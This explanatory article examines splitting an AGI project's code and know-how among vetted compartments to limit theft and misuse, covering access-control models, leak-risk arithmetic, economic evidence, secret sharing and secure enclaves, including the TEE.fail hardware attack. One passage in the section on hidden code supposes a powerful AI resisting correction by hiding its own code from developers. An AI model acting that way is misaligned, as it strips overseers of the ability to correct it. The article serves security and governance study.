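# Dividing the code and know-how of an AGI project among vetted groups to limit misuse

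## What is the proposal, and what would have to be kept apart?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Anyone who can build or copy such a system can also misuse it, so one proposed safeguard is to organise the work so that almost nobody has everything needed to build it. The project restricts access to its full source code, the human-readable programs that train, run and connect the parts of the system. It assigns the key technical problems to separate groups, vets their members, and tells them only what their own task requires. For example, an engineer who speeds up the training programs on a particular chip does not learn how colleagues chose the training text, so if one of them defects, a rival gets only part of the know-how.

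Most of the vocabulary comes from government secrecy. A compartment is a defined body of information open only to the people on its access list. Need-to-know is the rule that a person gets information only if their task requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. Vetting means checking a person's background and loyalties before giving them access and again afterwards.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, as opposed to an accident, in which the system does damage that nobody intended. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers make it difficult or unappealing to gain improper access to a powerful model's dangerous capabilities, for example by admitting only vetted groups of users and approved kinds of use. Dividing the code and know-how applies the same restriction before the model is finished,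 to the people who build it, because they have access to things that customers don't.

### Whom it might have to stop

The safeguard would have to deal with four kinds of people, and it bears on them unequally.

An outside thief can break in over a network or in person. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction, describes both routes. In one scenario, hackers reach a system's code base and run it, perhaps without knowing how dangerous it is. In another, a military or terrorist group takes the code base by force. A leaker is an insider with legitimate access who passes on what they can reach, whether for money, out of conviction or through careless talk. Dividing the code and know-how helps most directly against these two threats, because a single break-in or leak then yields less.

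An insider who wants to use the system for private ends needs a login to the running model, not its source code or training history. Dividing the know-how therefore does little to prevent this kind of misuse unless the project also controls who may run the model, and for what. The head of the project is another risk, since that person can order the compartments opened and may well sign the access lists. Critch and Krueger list reasons why a system's own developers might knowingly release something disastrous: they may be indifferent to human survival, they may hope to threaten an enemy with it, or someone may have talked them into it with confusing moral arguments.

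The security literature is mostly about theft and leaks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the US research organisation RAND of how AI developers could guard their know-how. It addresses only loss of confidentiality, which covers theft, leakage and unauthorised replication. A project could meet every standard in such a study and still have a director who misuses the system.

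### How the idea entered writing on AGI

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives an early and detailed version of the proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the document in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI's strategy summary that year mentioned the criteria in one sentence and promised more. Rob Bensinger, a colleague, published the draft nearly unedited on 30 May 2022, after MIRI staff had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with.

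Two of Yudkowsky's six dimensions matter here, and he graded each in steps. One is "closure", a project's ability to keep its intellectual property inside a trustworthy section and to prevent its release by default. At the lowest grade, staff tolerate colleagues who prefer not to publish. At the next, a group that understands why secrecy matters works as a closed silo inside a more open organisation. At the highest grade he listed, which he called adequate, everyone on the project agrees with closure, and the project silos any information that not everyone needs to know. He added that if an adequate project merges with one a grade below, the result falls to the lower grade, because the closed part is again a silo in an open organisation.

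"Opsec", or operational security, is protection against theft. The most basic level is keeping strangers from wandering through the building, and higher levels add encryption and non-disclosure agreements. For adequate opsec, a project must screen all its members as for a government clearance and run its AGI code in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks. Even a major government should then need a special effort to steal the work unnoticed. Yudkowsky ranked military-grade security above that, but doubted that anyone could obtain it without making matters worse, given who would command it.

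His reasons differ somewhat from the ordinary worry about misuse. He expected that, for at least a year, a project would have an AGI that it could not yet safely direct to the one job he thought essential, preventing others from destroying the world with theirs. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and cause a catastrophe, intentionally or not. He most feared a thief who would lose control of the system. That argument depends on his view of how hard AGI is to control, but readers who reject that view still have reason to worry about a thief who keeps control and does harm on purpose.

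Yudkowsky's definition of opsec covers the code and any other information from which someone could recreate it within about a year. He guessed that if the key ideas and lessons leaked, others could build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. He did not explain how he reached this figure, and it is best read as a claim that much of the project's value lies in its ideas.

Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, proposed putting critical code modules under separate control so that no single party would hold them all, as with nuclear launch codes. The modules would be encrypted on a distributed ledger, a shared record that many computers keep and none controls. People would need a licence to use a module and separate permission to change it. Access might also require the consent of two-thirds, or even all, of the signatories to a set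 of agreed principles. The scheme was meant to address what Carlson called the Rogue Programmer problem, in which one person uses other people's work to take the last step to AGI and ignores the conditions under which they shared it. The paper sets out axioms and leaves much of the engineering open.

Critch and Krueger came closest to the proposal in its present form. One of their twenty-nine research directions, "reimplementation security", concerns how to prevent people from modifying or rebuilding an AI system in ways that make it unsafe. They imagined a large staff working on a system close to "prepotence", their word for the point at which nobody could stop the system from transforming the world. They suggested protocols that would let these developers run experiments and make changes without read access to the full source code. They offered this as a research problem and suggested starting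 with techniques for making programs unreadable.

Most of these writers assume that a thief would want the code. Yudkowsky pictured Russian intelligence stealing it, and Carlson supposed there would be a single self-programming algorithm that could fall into the wrong hands. The assumption fits an older picture of AGI that Drexler (2019) criticised in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler wrote that studies of superintelligent systems had typically treated the AI as a mind inside one rational agent, and proposed looking at how people actually produce AI systems, through research and development. If the end product is one mind in one program, anyone who copies the program has everything. But a development process has many inputs and leaves behind many products, only some of which are code.

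Once the material is divided this way, a project can decide about each part separately. A post published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, applies the same idea to openness in general. It distinguishes technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines, and argues for different rules for different parts because total secrecy and total openness both look bad. In the June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, named two assets to protect, neither of which was source code as such. One was the model weights, the file of learned numbers that training produces. The other was what he called algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs behind the model.

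### What each asset is worth on its own

A modern AI system depends on source code, a training recipe, data, weights, computing power and the staff's know-how. A thief who steals one of these does not get the others, so how useful the theft is depends on what the thief already has.

**Source code** gives a thief instructions for building and running a model, but not the model itself. The thief still has to gather data, find enough computers, hire people who can understand an unfamiliar code base, and pay for the training. Much of the value of stolen code is in the recipe it records, the particular combination of techniques and settings that makes training work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such a recipe can exist in code, internal documents and developers' heads at once. Locking the code repository would therefore still leave the documents and the developers as possible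 sources.

**Training data** is less valuable to a thief. Developers built earlier language models largely on text from the internet, which a rival can collect too. Choosing and cleaning that text was the hard part. Likewise, the RAND study's definition of an insight excludes raw datasets but includes new methods of curating data at scale. A thief with a well-curated dataset would save some work but still need the training recipe, the computers and the staff.

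**Computing power** is not a secret and can't be copied onto a drive. It matters because most of what a thief could steal is useless without it, and because better methods can partly replace it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a year of progress in methods is equivalent to having nearly three times as many computers.

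At that rate, a lead of a little over two years in methods is worth ten times the computing power, and a lead of nearly four and a half years is worth a hundred times. Aschenbrenner's estimate that well-kept secrets could be worth ten to a hundred times the computing power therefore requires a long lead or gains faster than the trend, and he expected both. But the trend describes the whole field in years when, as he notes, AI developers published nearly everything. It shows how much methods matter, but a thief's gain would depend on how much of them is still unpublished.

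The RAND study uses the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of the exchange. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, and better methods explain at least part of that saving. DeepSeek's best-known figure, $5.6 million, exaggerates the saving because it covers only the final training run of V3. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

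**Model weights** come closest to the single prize of the older picture. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model, adapt it with further training and get around the safety measures the developer placed between the model and its users. A thief needs no research of their own, and running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them. They are easy to guard in one respect, because the file can be kept on a few locked-down servers and off every laptop. Splitting knowledge among groups adds little protection for weights, since the task is to secure a single file.

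The weights of an AGI would be more useful to a thief than those of earlier models. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that a thief would gain little from the weights of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, without the recipe for making the next one. He worried about the theft of a model that could do AI research, because a rival far behind could use it to work on the missing methods. If he is right, a thief could use the weights of a model near AGI to recover much of the project's know-how, so even dividing that know-how perfectly would protect very little if the weights were stolen.

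**Algorithmic insights** are techniques or pieces of design know-how that materially improve AI systems, wherever they are held. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort them by when they apply:

- Before and during training: the design of the network, the training algorithm, the choice of data. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, belongs here.
- After training: cheap methods that improve a finished model, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
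- In use: methods that make the model run faster or answer better, for example by compressing it or by having it reason in steps.

Knowledge that is already public does not count, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

A stolen insight does not give the thief a working model right away, but the thief can apply it to successive generations of models and adapt it to whatever machines they own. The RAND study gives the example of a hypothetical adversary who obtained the core of RLHF before its inventors described it publicly. That adversary could have made every language model it trained afterward markedly more usable. Using an insight this way requires computing power, data and engineers. A thief without them might sell the insight to someone better equipped, or use it to fill one particular gap.

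Weights help almost any thief with access to hardware, while insights into training mainly help states and large companies, since a small criminal group will not be training a frontier model. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods applied after training or during use cost little, and that anyone can apply them to publicly available models. A small team, or even one person, could use a stolen method to make such a model considerably more capable. If the aim is to stop small groups, these methods may need tighter compartments than discoveries about training.

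**Staff know-how** overlaps with the insights but also includes what nobody wrote down: which experiments failed, which settings are easy to get wrong, and what to try when a training run goes wrong. A rival that hires away an engineer gets no files and must rebuild everything, but with fewer dead ends. Know-how is also the one asset that a project cannot take back, because former employees remember what they learned.

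### Why some insights are harder to guard than others

Insights vary so much that a single rule for protecting them would be wrong for most. The RAND study lists four properties that determine how exposed an insight is.

The secrets differ first in size. At one extreme is a new way of phrasing prompts, or a tuning trick that one colleague can explain to another in a few sentences. Anyone can memorise it, and no search at the door will find it. At the other extreme is a complete custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. A thief would have to move all that code, which takes time and leaves traces.

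Access means the number of people whose work requires the insight. A small research team can keep some secrets, but many techniques are useless until engineers and operations staff apply them, and each additional person might leak. Medium means where the insight is held, which determines how someone would try to get it. Hackers target code and documents, while knowledge in people's heads can be obtained by recruiting them or listening to them talk. Observability means how much an outsider can infer without stealing anything. A subtle change to training may leave no visible sign in the finished product. But competitors could see the idea of models that reason at length before they answer as soon as such models were on sale, and compartmentalization could not have hidden it for longer.

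A thief would also want an insight more if it carried over to many kinds of model and hardware and if it stayed valuable for years. Some techniques work only in one niche, and some lose their value within weeks because something better replaces them or someone else makes the same discovery.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey. Participants in their workshop observed that the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The evidence is the judgement of twenty specialists consulted in 2025, ten of them in person, and nobody has measured the relation. But an example as important as the transformer is enough to show that a project cannot rely on its best ideas being too large to leak easily.

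This limits what division can do. A project can split a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines among many groups so that no one has more than a fraction, but anyone who knows a trick that fits in three sentences knows all of it. The project can only control how many people know such a trick.

Aschenbrenner was optimistic about that number. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets in 2024, but he thought that probably only dozens at a given company truly needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if more had to know the basic idea. Quantitative trading firms also gave him hope, because they keep their secrets even though people in the business had told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. The comparison is encouraging, though it rests on anecdote. It is more troublesome that the larger group has to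 know the basic idea. The idea behind a large pipeline is of little use without the details, but for something as compact as attention, the idea is most of what a competent rival would need.

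## How can the work be divided so that few people hold the whole, and how much does that help?

The project starts by listing everything a team would need to train and run the system. The list should record who uses each item now and where it exists. The project can rule out dividing the model weights and the shortest tricks, because splitting does not protect them. That leaves the larger bodies of know-how: the network design, data selection and cleaning, the training recipe, the methods applied after training, and the software that runs the finished model for users.

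### Drawing the boundaries

The project then decides where each compartment ends. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several possible boundaries. Some follow the stages of production. For example, a company could keep new network designs separate from techniques for processing training data, or methods for speeding up a finished model separate from details of the infrastructure it runs on. It might also separate research prototypes from production systems, or what it can already do from what it plans to investigate next. Finally, it could separate innovations that help AI development in general from those specific to potentially dangerous capabilities.

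That last boundary is the most directly relevant to misuse. The others mainly protect a company's lead, since a thief who gets through one of them still has to build a frontier model. But someone who wants a model's help with a weapon may need only the techniques that make it good at that task.

The work is best divided where each group needs to know little about how the others do theirs. The management scholars Baldwin and Henkel (2015) explain in *Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection* why this is possible. In a well-separated system, the designers of one module need to know the rules for connecting it to the others, but not how the others work inside. A data group, for example, could deliver text in an agreed format and quantity without the training group ever seeing the filters that selected it.

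The groups need to ask each other questions, so the project must define what an answer may contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose training group has a recipe that saves a great deal of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training text before she decides what to collect next. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. With compartments, someone in the training group writes her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, leaving out the techniques and settings. An attacker who takes over her account then gets the summary instead of the recipe.

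Somebody has to fit the groups' results together, so the project appoints integrators, who see several compartments or all of them. It vets everyone before they join a compartment, and vets the integrators most thoroughly because they can leak the most. Each compartment has an access list, with an owner who adds names, records why each person needs access and removes those who no longer do. The list has to include the technicians who maintain the computers and backups, because they can copy the files even if they understand little of the research.

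### The rule for who may read what

Governments developed a paper system for such lists, and computer scientists later turned it into a rule that a machine can check. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) describes the paper version. Each document has a sensitivity level, which in the United States runs from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret. It may also belong to one or more compartments, such as one for nuclear weapons information. A reader needs a high enough clearance and separate admission to every compartment marked on the document.

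Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, wrote this as two conditions, both of which must hold before a program acting for a user may open a file:

- level of the user ≥ level of the file
- categories of the user ⊇ categories of the file

The symbol ⊇ means that the user's set of categories includes every category in the file's set. Suppose a file on how the training recipe interacts with the data mix has the label "secret; recipe, data". Ana has a secret clearance but only the category "data", so she can't open it. Ben has both categories but only a confidential clearance, so he can't open it either. Carla, an integrator with a secret clearance and the categories "recipe", "data" and "architecture", can open it. A director with a top secret clearance and no categories can't, so the rule enforces need-to-know regardless of rank.

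Bell and LaPadula proved that if every existing access meets both conditions at the start, and the system grants new access only when both hold, the system will never violate them. The proof still holds if the project later raises people's clearances, gives them more categories or loosens the labels on files. The opposite changes troubled them, and they suspected that a system allowing such changes might not be workable. An AI project would often need to make those changes. It may learn only after months of work that a technique is valuable, and tightening the label then means shutting out people who have already read the file and remember it.

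*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives a rule for labelling information combined from several sources. Its example is a system with medical, financial and criminal records. A file that draws on medical and financial records takes both labels, and its contents may flow only to places that have both. Under the same rule, in a project with five compartments, an integrator's report on how all five parts fit together carries all five labels, so hardly anyone else may read it.

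This rule, followed strictly, lets information flow up to the integrators but never back down. Carla could read the architecture group's results but could not use them in an instruction to the data group. A working project therefore needs exceptions, in which someone removes the sensitive parts of a document and gives it a less restrictive label, as Dr. Chen's colleague did. It is hard to know when enough has been removed, which Landwehr calls the sanitisation problem. He also describes the aggregation problem, that pieces which are harmless separately can be sensitive together, and he gives the example of a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". He leaves both problems to the judgement of the document's author and a security officer.

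A document can reveal secret information even if it contains none. Denning pointed out that when a program changes one value only if a second value is zero, an observer who sees no change still learns that the second value isn't zero. Similarly, if Carla tells the data group to stop collecting a certain kind of text, the group learns something about how training went.

### How much splitting reduces the risk

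A secret is less likely to leak when fewer people know it. If each person who knows it has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, then n people all keep it with probability 0.999ⁿ, and the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 63% for 1,000 people and about 2% for 20, though the 0.1% is only illustrative. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given much the same reason for limiting who knows what there.

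Suppose that 100 people work on the project in five compartments of 20, and that a rival needs the contents of all five. Each compartment has about a 2% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance that all five leak in the same year is 0.0198⁵, or about 3 in a billion. The chance that at least one leaks is about 9.5%, the same as the chance of a leak if all 100 people knew everything.

| Arrangement | Chance per year that something leaks | Chance per year that the whole leaks |
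|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people know everything | 63% | 63% |
| 100 people know everything | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 20 people know everything | 2% | 2% |
| Five compartments of 20, no integrators | 9.5% | 3 in a billion |
| The same, plus five integrators | 10% | 0.5% |
| The same, plus one administrator who can copy every file | 10% | 0.6% |

If five integrators know everything, there is a 0.5% chance each year that at least one of them leaks the whole. This is more than a million times the 3-in-a-billion risk from the compartments, so the compartments add almost nothing to the total risk. Dividing the work still cuts the yearly risk of losing the whole by a factor of 19, from 9.5% if all 100 people know everything to 0.5%. That is a substantial gain, but far smaller than the compartments would give without integrators. As a rule of thumb, the risk falls by a factor equal to the number of people on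 the project divided by the number who know everything. Removing one integrator therefore reduces the risk more than adding a sixth compartment.

Similarly, if better vetting halved everyone's chance of leaking, the risk that all five compartments leak would fall about thirtyfold, but the risk from the integrators would only halve.

The risks grow over time because a project can't take back what has leaked. Over ten years, each compartment has an 18% chance of leaking at least once, and the chance that all five leak rises from 3 in a billion to about 1 in 5,000. The integrators' risk rises to nearly 5%, and the chance that at least one compartment leaks reaches 63%.

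The calculation also overstates the risk by counting five leaks as a loss of the whole even if they go to five different rivals, none of whom could then build the system. But treating four leaks out of five as harmless underestimates the danger, since a capable outsider may be able to work out the missing part.

### What breaks the independence assumption

The figure of 3 in a billion comes from multiplying five small probabilities, which is valid only if a leak in one compartment doesn't make a leak in another more likely. Anything the compartments share can break that assumption. Suppose all five keep their files on one storage system, and intruders have a 1% chance of breaking into it in a given year. The chance of losing the whole is at least 1%, twice the risk from the integrators, however carefully the project has divided its staff. A single administrator with access to all the files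 adds 0.1%, which is more than 300,000 times the risk from the compartments on their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shared databases and file systems as possible routes for an attacker, and at their stricter levels they want compartments to share as little as possible. They also want outside assessors to look for forgotten paths between compartments.

Dividing the work also helps less when people in different compartments are close to each other. Baldwin and Henkel use the word "clan" for a group whose members have common values and act together, such as a family or a close team. For example, when the fund manager John Meriwether left the bank Salomon Brothers, six other managing directors followed him to his new firm. If five such friends work in five different compartments, they make one decision as a group instead of the five separate ones the project had counted on, and they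 can pool what they know. If they all work in one compartment, they can do less damage because they can take only that compartment with them. A project should therefore find out who is close to whom before it assigns people, although doing so is intrusive.

A spy service chooses whom to recruit, so the assumption that people leak at random doesn't hold. Once it has recruited someone in one compartment, it will look for a colleague in the next, or directly approach an integrator.

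### What economists have found

Rulers and companies divided secrets among people long before AI. Baldwin and Henkel describe how Augustus, Elector of Saxony, protected his monopoly on European porcelain in the eighteenth century. At first he imprisoned the inventor in a fortress. When the inventor was near death, Augustus ordered him to teach the formula for the paste to one successor and the secrets of the glaze to another, so that neither could make porcelain alone. In the 1960s the tyre company Michelin separated the manufacture of steel belts from the production of the tyres and did not rotate employees between the two. Only a handful of very senior managers, Michelin's integrators, knew the entire process, and the arrangement depended on their loyalty.

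Baldwin and Henkel built a mathematical model of such cases. An owner has a secret that N employees need for their work, and the courts do not protect it. Each employee is trustworthy with probability t, and the others will defect if it pays. A monopoly on the secret is worth V. One defector is enough to set up a rival firm, after which each firm is worth only αV, where α is less than one half. If the owner simply trusts everyone, the expected value of the business is

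[tᴺ + α(1 − tᴺ)] V.

The term tᴺ is the probability that all N employees are trustworthy, calculated the same way as 0.999ⁿ above. The owner can instead pay people to stay. Since a lone defector could gain αV, the owner must pay every employee that much and keeps (1 − αN)V. The third option in the model is to license the secret to a competitor in advance for a total value of 2αV, but a project that wants to prevent misuse can hardly do that.

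Dividing the secret into M modules, with N/M employees on each, makes both trusting employees and paying them more valuable to the owner. How much more valuable trusting becomes depends on what a module is worth without the others. In a $100 million business with ten employees, each trustworthy with a probability of 95%, and α equal to 0.05, trusting them is worth about $62 million and paying them leaves $50 million. If the work is split into two modules of five people, and each module can earn money separately, trusting is worth about $79 million and paying leaves $75 million. If the modules are worthless apart, the owner loses only when someone defects from each, and trusting is worth about $95 million.

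Some parts of an AI system are more useful on their own than others. A design for a new kind of network may be of little use without the recipe for training it, but a method for improving a finished model can be valuable by itself. Baldwin and Henkel describe a similar situation at IBM, whose System/360 computer let customers attach disk drives and printers as separate modules. Many new firms soon sold competing devices, and defecting IBM employees had started many of those firms. Division protected porcelain and tyres because nobody sold the halves separately, but it did little for IBM because a rival could copy one module and plug it into a customer's machine. Thieves can likewise apply a stolen method to a publicly available model. For methods that work on finished models, the relevant risk is therefore the 2% chance that their own compartment leaks, and keeping the other four secret does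 not reduce it.

Baldwin and Henkel assume in their model that people defect for money. A bonus won't stop someone who leaks out of conviction or under threat. They also have no data on what share of employees is trustworthy. They present the historical cases as illustrations and leave testing to others.

Multinational companies provide some evidence, because many do research in countries where the law protects inventions poorly and a local employee could take what they learn to a competitor. To find out how these companies avoid losing their inventions, Zhao (2006), in *Conducting R&D in Countries With Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, began by interviewing researchers and managers at foreign companies' laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai in 2002. The interviewees were not very worried about theft. They said that imitators lacked the company's accumulated expertise and that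 each piece of the work was of little use without the rest. Intel's start-up software, for instance, ran only on Intel chips. When a project came close to a saleable product, the company might watch it more closely or move it to another country.

In Zhao's model, a company has two research projects that are worth more together than separately. The chance that imitators copy a project depends on the country it is in, and the company loses the extra value of the combination only if they copy both. If each project is worth 10 alone and the pair is worth 100, and the chance of imitation is 5% at home and 40% abroad, the company expects to lose about 21 with both projects abroad. Keeping one at home reduces the expected loss to about 6, because imitators are then unlikely to copy both, and cheaper research staff abroad may well make up for that loss.

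To test this, Zhao examined the patents of 1,567 American companies and measured how often a company's later patents cited its own earlier inventions, as a sign that their value stayed inside the company. *Doing R&D in Countries with Weak IPR Protection* (Zhao, 2004), an earlier draft of the study, reports that among the 227 companies that did research in countries with weak protection, the company's own later patents were 20% to 30% less likely to cite inventions from abroad than inventions from home. For inventions from countries with weak protection, that difference almost disappeared. Companies seem to have sent the work that was most useful to themselves to the riskier places. The data do not measure theft, and patents are public documents, so this is evidence about how companies divide their research and only indirectly about whether dividing it keeps secrets.

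*Do R&D investments in weak IPR countries destroy market value?* (2021) comes closer to measuring outcomes. It covers 1,763 cross-border research investments by 117 leading multinationals. New research investments in countries with weak intellectual property protection lowered a company's market value on average, but not if the company had tied its research units closely together. Such companies also limited how much knowledge escaped to local firms. In countries with strong protection, however, tying research units together lowered market value.

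That study is the best evidence here that interdependent parts are safer to expose, and it supports giving each group a piece that is useless on its own. But the companies created the interdependence with research teams drawn from several units and countries, whose members talked to each other. A compartmented project would forbid much of that contact, so the study gives little evidence about whether groups can still do good research when they can't speak freely.

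### When a problem resists division

Some work is hard to divide well. Baldwin and Henkel start from a system in which every design decision affects all the others, so everyone working on it needs unrestricted access. AI training is partly like this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that research teams often need broad access to insights about training so that they can test and refine them. When a large training run starts to go wrong, the cause may be in the data, the settings, the machines, or some combination of these. If a separate group checks each one, all three may miss a problem that comes from a combination.

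The project can respond by appointing more integrators, but going from five to 20 raises the yearly chance of losing the whole from 0.5% to 2%. The project would then be no safer against a total loss than if those 20 people had kept everything to themselves, and it would also have the trouble of running five compartments. It can instead ban overlapping access, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do at their strictest level for staff in the most sensitive compartments. Somebody must still combine the results, and if that person sees only cleaned summaries, the quality of the system depends on how much the summaries leave out. Cryptography may ease the problem for some tasks by letting people run code they cannot read, but finding the cause of a failure usually requires reading the code.

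Discovery is even harder to divide. Dr. Chen could ask for a summary because she already knew that the recipe depended on the data. A researcher can't ask another compartment for a solution she doesn't know exists, and the people there don't know that she needs it. The project can't list at the start which pieces of knowledge will need to be combined. It could let one small team explore without compartments and divide the work only once an idea needs hundreds of engineers. If that team has 20 members, the project accepts a 2% yearly risk on whatever they know, so it has to choose them very carefully.

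Compartments also become less effective as the project changes. A new network design may alter what the data group has to supply, and the project must then redraw the compartments and move people between them. Those people still know what they learned before the move. After several reorganisations, some employees will have worked in three or four compartments, although the access lists will show each of them in only one.

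## Can people work on code they are not allowed to read?

In a divided project, a developer often has to change one part of a program without being allowed to read the others. Critch and Krueger wanted protocols for this situation because anyone who can read a powerful system's code can also build a larger version of it, or one without its safety limits. For the same reason, they suggested scrambling the code of any public system that could become dangerous if scaled up, and monitoring who has enough hardware to reverse-engineer it. They wanted the scrambling to work with present-day machine learning without slowing it down much.

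A powerful AI system that resisted correction could use the techniques that hide code from developers to stop people from repairing its own code. A project can guard against this by leaving a readable copy with a few trusted people. Those people then pose the same risk as other integrators, and their copy goes out of date if the system can change its own code.

With existing techniques, a company can let developers use a component without reading its code. It can put the component on a server where developers can send inputs and receive outputs but can't open the files. The server's administrators can still read everything, as can an intruder who takes over one of their accounts. Running the code without letting administrators see it is harder.

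### Splitting a secret into shares

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret so that a chosen number of people can recover it together, while any smaller number learn nothing. Suppose the secret is 42, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The project picks a random number, here 7, and uses the line

f(x) = 42 + 7x (modulo 101),

where "modulo 101" means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The three people receive f(1) = 49, f(2) = 56 and f(3) = 63. The secret is f(0).

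The holders of 49 and 56 see that the line rises by 7 at each step, so they go back one step from 49 and get 42. The holders of 49 and 63 see a rise of 14 over two steps and reach the same answer. Someone with only the 49 doesn't know the slope. A secret of 10 with a slope of 39 would produce that share, and so would a secret of 90 with a slope of 60, because 150 leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 101. Each of the 101 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so the share gives no information about the secret, however much computing power its holder has.

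A file is a long string of numbers, so the method works on source code too, although it is more efficient to encrypt the file and apply the method only to the key. If each of the three holders has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least two do is about 3 in a million.

But a computer can't run a single share of the code, so the holders must normally put the code back together on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy it. Secret sharing therefore protects files in storage, and it can ensure that two people agree before a run starts. Critch and Krueger mention a simpler way to require agreement, a program that starts only after several users enter their passwords. They point out that such a system is useless if the people who share control of it keep shutting it down.

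### Sealing the machine

One solution is to reassemble the code in a secure enclave, where the administrator can't see it. An enclave is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 chips. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system never receives, and it detects tampering. In a step called attestation, it also signs a measurement of the software loaded at the start, so that someone elsewhere can check what is running before sending it any secrets. The holders of a secret could agree to release their shares only to an enclave running a program they have all approved.

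The protection causes little slowdown. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in this business, ran the same jobs with it on and off. It slowed the running of large models by 1% to 3% and training on the eight chips by 10% to 13%. Poorly configured software slowed by 30% to 40%. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on an earlier Nvidia chip, the H200, the slowdown was high for small jobs and fell as they grew. If the figure for training on eight chips held for the thousands in a real run, the slowdown would cost $10 million to $13 million on a $100 million training run. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle.

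Enclaves meet Critch and Krueger's standard of speed, but the project must trust the hardware. Nvidia's H100 leaves the chip's own memory and the links between chips unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), though the next generation encrypts both. The Hacker News (October 2025) reported an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, including some of the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with those keys can run AI work unprotected on a machine that appears to be protected. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, and both Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope for their products.

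TEE.fail requires physical access to the server. An AI project's own technicians have such access, and they are among the insiders the enclave should keep out, so this requirement may be less reassuring for the project than for a company mainly worried about hackers. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root key from the first generation of AMD's current enclave technology with software alone.

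Even so, an enclave makes theft harder. An administrator who could once copy a file in seconds must now open a server and attach a device, or know of a flaw in the chip. Guards and cameras can catch someone opening a server.

### Computing without putting the pieces together

Secure multi-party computation lets people compute with secrets without reassembling them. Suppose the three people who share the secret 42 also share a second secret, 10, using the line 10 + 5x. Their new shares are 15, 20 and 25. Each person adds their two shares, which gives 64, 76 and 88. These lie on the line 52 + 12x, so any two people can recover 52, the sum of the secrets, although nobody has seen the 42 or the 10.

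Multiplication is harder than addition because multiplying two lines gives a curve, which two points can't determine, so the holders must exchange messages to get back to a line. Running a language model takes billions of multiplications, plus other steps that are neither sums nor products, which need even more messages.

The project has to trust the holders not to collude, since any two of them could pool their shares. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) notes that most systems also require trusting the holders to follow the procedure, and that even a well-protected system can reveal how long a text was and how much data moved.

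Multi-party computation also suits weights better than source code. In its standard form, it hides the numbers, but everyone involved knows which operations they are carrying out. To hide the program too, the project would have to treat it as secret data and run it through a general-purpose interpreter, which would take more computation.

Homomorphic encryption needs only one computer, which never receives the key. It encrypts numbers so that arithmetic on the encrypted versions produces the encrypted result. Each operation adds a little random noise, and before the noise makes the result unreadable, the computer must reduce it with a step called bootstrapping, which takes a lot of computation. The project has to trust whoever holds the decryption key, and trust that the mathematical problem behind the encryption is hard to solve.

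Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems that run language models and similar networks under one or both of these methods. The largest model under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, or learned numbers. That record dates from 2024, and public models now exceed a trillion. From the published measurements, Das and colleagues projected how long larger models would take to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word:

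| Method | Published, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party, two parties and a helper | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
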